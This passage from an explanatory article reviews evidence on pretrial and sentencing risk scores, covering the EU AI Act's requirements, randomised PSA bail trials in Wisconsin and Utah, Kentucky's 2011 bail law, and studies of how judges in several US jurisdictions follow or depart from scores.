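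Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and by which measures. The Act sets no minimum AUC and leaves open whether 0.68 would be enough for a report to a criminal court. The consistency requirement would be easier to apply to a case like OxRec's, where the software never performed as its designers intended.

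Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its results correctly, and disregard or override them. These people must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. Dutch officers could override OxRec but had little way of knowing when they should, because their software hid the weights and their training did not explain when the score was less reliable.

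These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act and postponed them, citing late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). According to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, the rules for high-risk systems of the kind courts and probation services use will now apply from 2 December 2027. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but under the same regulation they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Systems already in use may have longer to comply. Before the amendments, the inspectorate gave OxRec's deadline for most of the requirements as 2 August 2030.

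## Randomised trials of a bail score in Wisconsin and Utah

The power to override a score is useful only if people use it well, and it was impossible to tell from the Dutch records how far OxRec had influenced the officers who agreed with it. Two American trials measured how a bail score influenced judges. In Dane County, Wisconsin, and in four Utah counties, judges received a score from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in about half of cases, chosen effectively at random, and decided the rest without it. The PSA is a published nine-factor instrument used in dozens of US jurisdictions, including New Jersey.

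### Nine facts and three results

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for the research behind the PSA and later helped to fund the work on both trials. According to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), the foundation wanted an instrument that would be informative anywhere in the country and would not require an interview with the arrested person, which is expensive and can raise legal problems. The PSA therefore uses only age, the current charge and criminal history. It does not use race or sex, and a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019) says it also leaves out housing, employment, mental health and drug use. It considers only the adult criminal record, according to Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018).

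The PSA produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a missed court date and one for the risk of a new arrest before trial, and a flag for the risk of a violent arrest. Anyone can work these out from the points in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the organisation that supports courts using the instrument. The table uses the example of a 22-year-old arrested for shoplifting who has another charge pending, one conviction for a minor non-violent offence and one missed court date last year, but has never had a jail sentence. A dash means the fact does not count towards that result.

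| Fact | Missed court date | New arrest | Violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No felony conviction | – | 0 | – |
| No violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No older missed court date | 0 | – | – |
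| No earlier sentence to incarceration | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

The pending charge accounts for three of the seven points for a new arrest, although no court has convicted the defendant of it. If the prosecutor dropped that charge, the new-arrest score would fall from 5 to 3. The court-date score would stay at 4, because three points and four points convert to the same score. Turning 23 would also lower the new-arrest score, from 5 to 4. If the arrest had been for a violent assault, the defendant would have had four points in the last column, enough for a violence flag. The other two scores would be the same, because neither depends on the current charge.

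To avoid human error, the organisation's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to add up the points by hand and requires a computer to do it. Every report must show the three results separately, along with the answers for all nine factors. A defence lawyer can still repeat the sum on paper in a few minutes, and a wrong weight like the one in the Dutch software would be much easier to spot on such a report.

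The PSA produces only scores, and the advice comes from a local decision-making framework that reflects local law, resources and tolerance of risk. Newer guidance from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, *How the PSA Works*, calls this framework a Release Conditions Matrix. Both trials tested the scores and the advice together, so their findings about the PSA are also about the local framework.

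### What the score changed in Dane County

Dane County, which includes the city of Madison, ran its trial from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. Only the clerk knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors could not time a case to obtain or avoid a score (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). Defendants in the two groups had similar recorded backgrounds.

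At the hearing, the judge (formally a court commissioner) chose between cash bail and a signature bond, the local name for release on recognizance. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family or time in the area. The bail decision does not always determine whether a defendant is jailed, because some people pay cash bail and some given a signature bond may still be held for immigration authorities or another court.

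The published analyses use only the first year of cases. Greiner and colleagues' interim report covers 2,262 arrests, which they estimated provided about a fifth of the information the full trial would yield. Imai and colleagues kept only each person's first arrest, which left 1,891 cases. This reduces the risk that a score the judge saw in one case would affect a later decision about the same person.

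The judge was about as lenient with the score as without it, giving signature bonds to 705 of 948 defendants (74%) with the score and 705 of 943 (75%) without. The score slightly changed who received one. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. The standard error, the typical size of chance variation, is 2.0 percentage points, so the increase of 5.6 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

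The 69.9% agreement comes from cases in which the judge had not seen the recommendation, so none of it was due to the score. The PSA's estimated effect in the trial is the increase of about six points. The 78% agreement between Dutch probation officers and OxRec had no baseline of unaided decisions to compare with.

Greiner and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their larger set of arrests. When the printout showed a lower risk, the judge tended to require cash less often or ask for less of it, and generally did the opposite when it showed a higher risk. They called this change statistically significant but mild. The printout also made decisions vary less from case to case, and this effect was stronger. They found no significant difference in days spent in jail, missed court dates, new arrests or several measures of racial fairness. Imai and colleagues found evidence, which they called only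 suggestive, that the score made decisions milder for women and stricter for men with high scores, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes.

### Comparing errors that nobody can observe

Closer agreement with the recommendation is an improvement only if the recommendation is right, so Ben-Michael and colleagues counted judges' errors. They defined an error as giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is arrested again, or requiring cash from someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. The court can observe the first kind of error but not the second, which is the selective labels problem.

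Randomisation solves part of this problem. Since chance made the two groups alike, about the same share of each would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Everyone in that share received either a signature bond, which was correct, or a needless demand for cash. If the judge correctly released more of them with the score, needless demands for cash must have fallen by the same amount:

change in needless cash bail = −(change in correct releases)

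In the counts Imai and colleagues published for new arrests, 494 of the 943 defendants without the score (52.4%) received a signature bond and had no new arrest, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) with it. Correct releases rose by 0.7 points, so needless cash bail fell by about 0.7 points. Mistaken releases fell by 1.1 points, from 211 (22.4%) to 202 (21.3%). Total errors fell by a little under two points, but nobody can tell whether they fell from 40% to 38% or from 30% to 28%.

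A change of that size could easily be due to chance. Using an updated version of the data and adjusting for differences between defendants, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new arrests or violent arrests. They present these results as an illustration of their method, not as the final analysis of the trial, and describe their estimates as relatively precise. But the earlier, unadjusted counts imply a margin of error of about seven points either way for new arrests, so a modest improvement or a modest harm remains possible. The same judge also decided cases with and without the score. If seeing it in half of the cases changed how the judge thought about the other half, the trial would understate the score's effect.

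Judges in Dane County made every decision, but the researchers knew what the PSA recommendation would have been in each case. When the judge and the recommendation agreed, both were right or both were wrong, so the comparison between them depends only on the cases where they disagreed. In 20.7% of the cases without the printout, the judge gave a signature bond although the recommendation was cash, and the court could observe what those defendants did next. In another 9.4%, the judge required cash although the recommendation was release. Nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved on a signature bond, so the researchers calculated the best and worst possibilities.

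A hypothetical figure shows why that can be enough. Suppose that one in ten of the people in the 20.7% had a violent arrest, about twice the rate in the whole sample. Following the recommendation would have avoided mistaken releases in 2.1% of all cases but added needless cash bail in 18.6%, a net increase in errors of about 17 percentage points. Even if the recommendation had been right about everyone in the 9.4% and the judge wrong about all of them, following it would still have increased errors by about seven points overall.

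The real results were similar. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the recommendation alone would have produced significantly more errors than the judge made for missed court dates and violent arrests, whether or not the judge had the score. It would have required cash from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. They also tested a large language model in the judge's place. It also did worse than the judge, but this result is from 2024 and may not hold for current models.

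This is weaker evidence against the PSA than it may seem. The county could have made the advice less harsh by editing its framework, without changing any of the nine factors or their points. The framework also had several purposes. It might advise cash bail for someone who keeps missing court, and that advice will be counted as an error if the only test is whether the person has a violent arrest, which only 5% of defendants had.

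The comparison also treats needless cash bail and a mistaken release as equally bad. Somebody who considered a violent arrest ten times worse than needless cash bail might prefer the harsher advice. In the invented example, the mistaken releases it avoided would count for 21 points, against 18.6 for the needless cash bail, before accounting for the defendants whose behaviour nobody could observe. Imai and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that the recommendations were unnecessarily severe unless a county considers a new crime serious enough.

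### Decisions on paper in Utah

The Utah trial was larger, and its judges had less information. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests in Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber counties. Utah judges make the first bail decision online, while checking whether the police had good enough grounds for the arrest. There is no hearing, so neither the defendant nor a lawyer can speak. The judge sees the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history the judge chooses to look up and, for half of the defendants, the PSA. A later hearing can change the decision.

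The trial assigned people rather than cases to groups, so anyone in the score group stayed there if police arrested them again. It left out defendants with out-of-state records that Utah's software could not read. The researchers do not know how many people this excluded but believe the share was not huge. The trial was one of a series with similar designs at several sites.

The table compares the two trials. The percentages for advice followed are calculated from the published counts and percentages. "Release" means the judge did not require cash.

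| | Dane County, no score | Dane County, score | Utah, no score | Utah, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation was release | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge chose release | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Decision matched advice to release | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| Decision matched advice not to release | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |
| Decision matched advice overall | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

The recommendation was release in about two thirds of cases in both places. This was harsher than the Dane County judge's usual practice, since he or she released three quarters of defendants without any advice. Judges in Utah released fewer than one in five, so there the advice was far more lenient than their decisions. To predict whether a bail score will lead to more or less detention, a court therefore needs to know how its judges already decide.

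Utah judges set cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases without the score and 46.1% with it. About 1.5 percentage points of that fall arose because the group with the score happened to include slightly fewer people recommended for release. A fairer comparison includes only defendants recommended for release. Judges released 20% of them without the score (13.3 out of 66.0) and 28% with it (18.0 out of 64.1), so even when they had the advice, they rejected it in 72% of these cases.

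Imai and colleagues tested whether decisions with the score were better overall when the harms of bail and crime are weighed, but they do not report a significance test for these differences. Still, chance is not a plausible explanation for the eight-point gap, because each group had more than 3,000 defendants with advice to release and the gap's standard error is only about one point.

Agreement between judges' decisions and the score's advice rose by about six points in both trials, even though Utah's judges had little information besides the score. Most of the increase came in the kind of case where judges had disagreed with the advice most often. In Utah this meant more releases. In Dane County it meant more cash bail for people with higher scores, which offset the extra releases in other cases.

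The extra releases in Utah had no clear effect on crime. When the published rearrest rates are combined, 16.3% of defendants in the group without the score were rearrested within two years, compared with 17.1% in the group with it. This difference of 0.8 percentage points could be due to chance. Some increase would not be surprising, because people in jail cannot commit an offence that counts in this trial.

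### Would bail have changed the outcome?

Imai and colleagues' main objection to risk scores is that they estimate what a defendant will do if released without cash bail, but not whether bail would change that behaviour. This objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate score.

The researchers divide defendants into four types according to what would happen under each decision. The losses in the table are illustrative. A new arrest counts as a loss of 1, whichever decision came before it, and cash bail counts as a loss of 0.2 for its harm to the defendant and its expense to the public.

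| Type | If released | If given cash bail | Cost of release | Cost of cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No arrest | No arrest | 0 | 0.2 |
| Preventable | Arrest | No arrest | 1 | 0.2 |
| Hopeless | Arrest | Arrest | 1 | 1.2 |
| Backlash | No arrest | Arrest | 0 | 1.2 |

Cash bail is the better choice only for the preventable type. It is worst for the backlash type, people who commit an offence only because of the bail decision, perhaps because they lost a job during a week in jail. A risk score cannot separate preventable from hopeless defendants, since both would have a new arrest if released. It also cannot separate safe from backlash defendants.

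Two groups of 100 defendants can have the same 40% risk of arrest on release but respond differently to cash bail. Suppose each arrest counts as 1 unit of harm and each cash bail as 0.2. The first group has 30 preventable, 10 hopeless and 60 safe defendants. Releasing everyone results in 40 units of harm, while requiring cash from everyone results in 30, with 20 from the bail and 10 from the remaining arrests. The second group has 5 preventable, 35 hopeless, 5 backlash and 55 safe defendants. Releasing everyone again results in 40 units, but requiring cash results in 60, because bail adds 20 units and causes as many arrests as it prevents. An accurate risk score would be the same for both groups, although bail reduces total harm in the first and increases it in the second.

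In general, with these costs, cash bail for a whole group is worthwhile if

*c* < *P* − *B*

where *c* is the cost of cash bail, *P* is the share of preventable defendants and *B* is the share of backlash defendants. The limit is 0.3 for the first group and zero for the second. A judge who acts on the risk score alone would compare *c* with 0.4 in both groups, as if bail prevented every arrest.

The researchers propose a "triage score" that would estimate the chance that a defendant belongs to each type. They have not built one for any court, and doing so would be difficult because nobody can observe what the same person does both with and without bail. They offer a way to compare decisions once somebody has decided how bad each outcome would be.

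In Utah, the result depends on that choice. For every 100 defendants, judges without the score set cash bail for about 82, and 16.3 had a new arrest. With the score, they set it for about 76, and 17.1 had a new arrest. If cash bail is counted as a tenth as bad as an arrest, the weighted total is 24.4 without the score and 24.7 with it, so the judges did very slightly better alone. If it is counted as half as bad, the totals are 57.1 and 55.3, so they did better with the score. The totals are equal when cash bail is counted as about 0.16 of an arrest. This break-even point is very uncertain because the difference in arrests is uncertain. If the score caused no extra arrests, using it would be better whenever cash bail is given any weight at all. If the increase in arrests were at the upper end of its margin of error, the break-even point would be a little over 0.4.

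Imai and colleagues ran a fuller version of this comparison for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests. As they increased the penalty assigned to cash bail, decisions with the score were significantly better under more combinations of penalties. They also varied the penalty for an arrest that happened despite bail, and added one for regret, which applies when the other decision would have led to no arrest. A small regret penalty tended to favour the score, because it counted against needless bail and judges with the score required cash less often. A larger one weakened that advantage, because it also counted more heavily against releasing someone whose arrest bail would have prevented. For many combinations, the tests were inconclusive about which system was better.

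With only two possible decisions, this comparison of judges with and without the score requires few assumptions beyond randomisation. The researchers also searched for the best simple rule for setting bail, which requires the stronger assumption that nothing outside the file affects both the judge's decision and the defendant's later conduct. This is more believable in Utah than in most courts because there was no hearing and the researchers obtained the materials the judges saw. They used a language model to turn the officers' written accounts into data. For some costs, the best rule required cash much less often when it accounted for court dates missed despite bail.

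A triage score, unlike an ordinary risk score, could also lead courts that follow it to require cash bail mainly from the defendants least able to pay. Cash bail may prevent an arrest because the defendant wants the money back, or because the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail. The outcome data do not distinguish these reasons, so arrests of poor defendants may look more preventable than arrests of rich defendants with the same risk.

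## Judges who depart from bail scores: Kentucky, Texas and New York

Judges in the Utah trial usually rejected advice to release a defendant, even when they had seen it. Kentucky's legislature had tried to overcome such resistance with a 2011 law. Studies of bail in Kentucky, Texas and New York cover longer periods and many more judges than the Dane County trial did, and some examine whether judges have good reasons to depart from a score.

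### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) describes how the score reached judges around 2011. A court officer added up points from a checklist, mostly about criminal history. Within 24 hours of booking, the officer phoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and got a decision in a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but judges did not hear the total.

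Kentucky's House Bill 463, in force from 8 June 2011, required discussion of the risk level, which had been optional. It also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could still refuse if they gave a reason, and saying "flight risk" to the officer was enough.

The recommendation to release defendants without money bail covered about 90% of cases, whereas judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants that way. Albright calculates that a legislature satisfied with the 32% rate would have recommended release for scores below 4 instead of below 14.

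The law professor Megan Stevenson measured the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Release without having to post money rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but by the beginning of 2016 more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020). In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimated that releases of low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points, rather than 4, if judges had always followed the recommendation. The 4-point rise is presumably smaller than the 13-point rise because many people who no longer had to post money would otherwise have found it and left jail.

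Habit may not explain all of the decline. Kentucky changed how it calculated the score in June 2013, so judges in 2016 were responding to a different instrument as well as to a law that had been in force longer.

### What a recommendation adds to a score

Most courts introduce a score and advice based on it at the same time, as Dane County and the Utah counties did, so nobody can tell which one affected judges' decisions. Kentucky introduced the scores before the advice, so Albright could estimate the effect of the advice alone, using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013.

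The simplest comparison is between defendants covered by the new advice and high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. The first group's rate of release without money bail started at 31% and rose by 15 percentage points relative to the second group's. Even after the law took effect, judges required money from about half of the defendants whom the law recommended releasing without it.

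Some of the 15 percentage points could have come from judges who had never asked about the risk level before the law required it. Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk, which falls between scores of 13 and 14. The two groups were almost equally risky. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 percentage points, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" and because fewer of those below the line had felony convictions. The difference between the two gaps, 6.2 percentage points, is the estimated effect of the advice if judges had always heard the risk level.

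To check that condition, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the advice was the same on both sides and only the label changed. The label made a difference of 9.9 points after the law and 7.9 points before it, which suggests that judges had been using risk levels in about 80% of cases (7.9 divided by 9.9). The corrected effect of the advice, in percentage points, is

*R* = 6.2 − 0.20 × *L*

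where *L* is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". *L* can be anything from 0 to 8.1, so *R* is between 4.6 and 6.2. Judges released only 16% of people just above the line without money, which makes this an increase of roughly 30% to 40%. The estimate is less exact than it looks, because the data include under three months before the law.

Albright's explanation is that advice changes who gets the blame. In a simplified version of the model, a judge requires money if

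*P*(misconduct) × *blame* > *P*(detention) × *cost of detention*

where *blame* is what the judge expects to suffer if a released defendant commits a crime or misses court. Suppose the chance of misconduct is 20% and the blame is 10 units, so that release has an expected cost of 2. If requiring money has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, at a cost of 3 units to the judge, its expected cost is 1.5, and the judge requires money. Now suppose the legislature has recommended release, and the judge can point to the statute if something goes wrong. If that reduces the blame to 7 units, the expected cost of release drops to 1.4 and the judge releases the defendant. The prediction is still 20%.

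The easiest cases support this account. People arrested for a misdemeanor with no points on the risk score were obviously low risk, so judges learned nothing new from the score. Yet the share of these defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Blame is only one possible reason. The advice was in a statute, so some judges may have followed it out of respect for the legislature's policy. Others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. The data cannot separate these motives, but whichever applied, judges released more defendants without learning anything new about them.

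### Same score, different bail

In an earlier draft, Albright (2024) found that the law widened differences between Black and white defendants, even though it recommended the same thing for everyone with the same score. Before the law, judges released Black and white defendants in the low and moderate bands without money at similar rates, about 30% and 31%. The advice raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants. The difference held among people with identical scores. The main text of the 2025 version does not include this analysis.

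If judges had followed the advice in every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail, because they had higher scores on average. In practice they were 9.3 percentage points less likely.

Most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed the effect to vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with more Black defendants followed the advice less. Black people make up less than 5% of defendants in over half of Kentucky's counties and more than 30% in a few.

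A hypothetical example shows how this can happen even if no judge treats defendants differently by race. One county has 950 white and 50 Black defendants, and its judge responds to the advice by releasing an additional 18% of each group. Another county has 600 white and 400 Black defendants, and its judge releases an additional 6% of each group. Across the two counties, the advice leads to the release of an additional 13% of white defendants but only 7% of Black defendants.

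Judges in the second kind of county respond less to the advice, so defendants there lose its benefit, but the reason is unclear. Albright suggests that the advice may offer these judges less political cover, since Kentucky elects its judges. But the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether the county is rural. Something else about cities, such as their press or their crime, might explain it.

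### Two months in Travis County

The effect wore off much faster in Travis County, Texas, where a risk assessment policy took effect on a single date. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) used a regression discontinuity design to compare people booked just before that date with people booked just after it, who should be alike except for the policy. Bonds that required no money rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted beyond two months.

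These changes are relative, so if half of all defendants had been detained before the policy, a fall of 8.5% would mean about four fewer detained out of every 100. In an earlier version of the paper, Sloan and colleagues reported that poor defendants appeared to account for the results, which would be expected if the score mainly replaced bail they could not pay. The policy did not increase violent crime before trial, but the researchers found some evidence, which they call only suggestive, of more non-violent crime.

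This design is most reliable close to the start date. Other things in a court can change as time passes, so the early effects are more certain than the finding that they disappeared. Still, a county that evaluated its new score after six weeks would have reported a success that was no longer visible in its jail population by the end of the year.

Longer studies can also mislead if they simply compare results before and after a court adopts a score, because they may credit the score with changes it did little to cause. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the PSA in 2014 along with other reforms. According to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, the county then released more people, with no sign of more missed court dates or new charges. Fewer cases ended in guilty pleas, perhaps because fewer people were pleading guilty to get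 out of jail. But most of the changes in release happened before staff had completed the PSA report, so judges' use of the score can have contributed little to them.

Much of the favourable evidence on risk scores comes from comparisons of this kind. Jodi Viljoen and colleagues (2019) rated the overall strength of that evidence as low in their meta-analysis of 22 studies. Lawson and colleagues (2024) later reviewed 21 articles on race and found little sign that the tools widened disparities, but also reported a shortage of good studies, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note. Albright's results suggest one reason for caution about the finding on disparities, since a statewide average can hide large differences between counties.

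### How much better New York's judges could do

The best-known estimate of how much judges could improve their decisions by following scores comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues compared New York City judges with a machine-learning model built for the study. The model combined many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it.

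The researchers got around the selective labels problem by using the random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and 18 of them miss court, while a strict judge releases 80 and 15 miss court. The model then selects for detention the 10 of the lenient judge's 90 with the highest predicted risk. If 6 of those 10 missed court, the remaining 80 include 12 who did. This matches the strict judge's release rate with three fewer people missing court, and court records show the outcome for all 80 because the lenient judge released them.

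No records show how defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained would have behaved if released, so Kleinberg and his co-authors tried several assumptions. In their simulations, following the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. A city could not get both reductions in full, but it could get part of each. The model could also achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

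The study mainly measured missed court dates, so calling the outcome "crime" is misleading. The simulation also assumes that judges would always follow the model's recommendations. Kentucky's judges did not always follow such recommendations, even when a statute directed them to.

The study's findings about judges' errors are perhaps more valuable. Judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges detained additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offenses and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the accusation was serious. A second model, trained to imitate the judges instead of predicting misconduct, did better than the judges themselves, probably because it kept their usual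 way of weighing a case without their inconsistency from one day or defendant to the next.

One objection is that judges may have aims that the model ignores. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. A judge who detains many people may dislike missed court dates more than other judges do, which is a preference rather than a mistake. Rambachan therefore looked for decisions that accurate predictions could not explain under a wide range of preferences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report an estimate that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes of this kind. Handing only those decisions to an algorithm improved results, but whether handing over every decision would help depended on how one weighs jail against misconduct.

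### When New York judges follow the city's own tool

New York City has a simpler instrument, the Pretrial Release Assessment, which estimates the chance that a person will return to court. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* compares the assessment's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. "Release" in the table means release on recognizance.

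| | Violent felony | Non-violent felony | Misdemeanor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation was release | 79% | 77% | 92% |
| Judge chose release | 25% | 42% | 78% |
| Judge followed advice to release | 30% | 51% | 83% |

When judges departed from the advice, they were nearly always stricter. The figures imply that in violent felony cases, judges were stricter about 55% of the time and more lenient only 1% or 2% of the time. When the advice in these cases was release, judges set bail or ordered detention 41% of the time. In another 29%, they presumably released the defendant with conditions, such as supervision.

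Some of this resistance arises because the tool estimates only whether a person will return to court. A judge who refuses to release someone accused of a stabbing may accept that estimate but worry about another stabbing.

In violent felony cases, the tool recommended release for 78% of Black and Hispanic people and 77% of white people, but judges followed that advice for 43% of white, 32% of Hispanic and 26% of Black people. Concern about violence does not easily explain this difference. The Data Collaborative for Justice links it to judges' tendency to put too much weight on factors that correlate with race, including earlier convictions, missed court dates that had led to warrants, and unstable housing. The tool already takes criminal history and living situation into account, so a judge who departs from its advice because of them counts them twice.

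How often judges followed the tool's advice to release defendants also varied by borough, with the Bronx and Brooklyn highest and Staten Island lowest. Among people accused of a non-violent felony and recommended for release, those in the Bronx were 1.8 times as likely to be released as those in Manhattan or on Staten Island. These figures do not include what defendants did afterwards, so they cannot show whether the judges or the tool was right.

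### Whether departures improve decisions

In principle, judges can depart from a score because they may know something it leaves out. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) tested whether judges use that knowledge well. They studied 62 judges and, like Kleinberg and his co-authors, relied on the near-random assignment of cases. They compared the results of each judge's departures with those the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same number of people.

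About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it, and most of their departures were no better than random choices. The other 10%, around six judges, did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

To find out what the few successful judges did differently, the researchers collected case-report details that the algorithm did not use. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who were accused of violence against an adult. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of misconduct, and seem to have overreacted to striking events. Albright cites a finding from the same project that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Because there were so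 few successful judges, these explanations are suggestive at best.

This result is compatible with the Dane County trial, where following the PSA's advice alone would have produced more errors than the judge made, because the two comparisons measure different things. Angelova and her co-authors held the number of releases constant, so they tested whether judges or the algorithm better chose which people to release. In Dane County, the framework recommended cash bail far more often than the judge required it, and the judge avoided many errors by releasing more people. A judge who is worse than an algorithm at ranking defendants can still be right to ignore advice that is too harsh for nearly everyone.

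Departures look harder to defend where the advice is lenient. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, found that 15% of judges followed fewer than 40% of recommendations to release, while 22% followed more than 70%. Judges who often followed the advice released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did. Yet defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate, and racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the advice more.

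If the two groups of judges had similar defendants, the stricter group detained many people with no measurable benefit to public safety. Anwar and colleagues found that judges who often departed from the scores penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the instrument did, much as in New York. Judges' age, area and previous occupation also helped to predict how often they followed the advice. The researchers' information about the judges left about half of the variation between them unexplained.

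*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how personal such habits can be in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The study tried to predict the decisions of 21 magistrates in 22,361 of the more serious misdemeanor cases, using short decision trees with at most five questions about matters such as age, pending cases and earlier warrants. For 17 of the magistrates, the trees matched at least 85% of decisions. The study did not examine how magistrates responded to a score.

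That figure makes the trees look more accurate than they are. The researchers had first removed the roughly 18% of cases that none of their good models could predict. Magistrates also refused release on a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would have been right about that often without using any details of the case. Some trees still predicted both releases and refusals accurately. The tree for Judge 4, for example, had an average accuracy of 93% across the two.

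The cases that the researchers removed are more useful to a court that wants to know when judges should depart from a score. The researchers read the files of 100 of these cases and found a reason in every one. In some, a form had the wrong box ticked. In others, the magistrate knew about charges in another county or how brutal an assault had been. A risk assessment instrument relying on the same database would have missed all of this, and a departure may well be justified in such cases. These cases were a minority, however, and in most of the others the magistrate was already applying something like a formula.

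Judges seldom followed the same formula. Magistrates' decisions in similar cases matched their own about 76% of the time, but matched each other's only about 55% of the time. The models for Judges 4 and 9 disagreed on 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger. A shared score could reduce such differences, though Kentucky's experience suggests that judges who follow different rules of their own also differ in how far they accept a common one.

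### The fear of automatic deference

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not show judges relying too much on risk scores, the automation bias that critics often warn about. The studies of bail largely support this conclusion. Judges in New York rejected most advice to release people accused of violent felonies. The effects in Kentucky and Travis County weakened with time, whereas growing deference would have strengthened them. Laboratory experiments also found modest effects. In one, by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's.

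But most of this evidence concerns judges who were reluctant to follow lenient advice, so it is a much weaker guide to how they treat high scores. A judge inclined to detain may dismiss a "low risk" score as naive but accept a "high risk" score as confirmation. In that case, scepticism about scores would not protect a defendant whose score was wrongly high.

The incentives that Albright describes point the same way. Following advice to release protects a judge from blame, and journalists reported that New York judges routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Ignoring a warning exposes an official to more blame. After a man released on low bail committed a killing, Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. A judge who remembers such a case may, after careful thought, detain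 a defendant with a high score without trusting the score at all.

The most direct evidence that judges can follow a wrong number comes from sentencing and involves human error. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl (2012) studied cases in which somebody had miscalculated the sentence that advisory guidelines recommended. Albright reports that errors in either direction changed the sentences judges imposed. The judges did not fully correct the errors, even though they were free to depart from the guidelines and had the facts of the case in front of them.

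## Virginia: a sentencing score and a law requiring a human decision

Virginia was the first state to make a risk score a formal part of its sentencing guidelines. Judges may ignore the guidelines and the score, and a statute bars appeals over a failure to follow the guidelines procedure. Since July 2025, another statute has required that a human make bail, sentencing and parole decisions. It defines an "artificial intelligence-based tool" so broadly that the term probably covers the old points worksheet used to calculate the risk score.

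### A tick-box on the cover sheet

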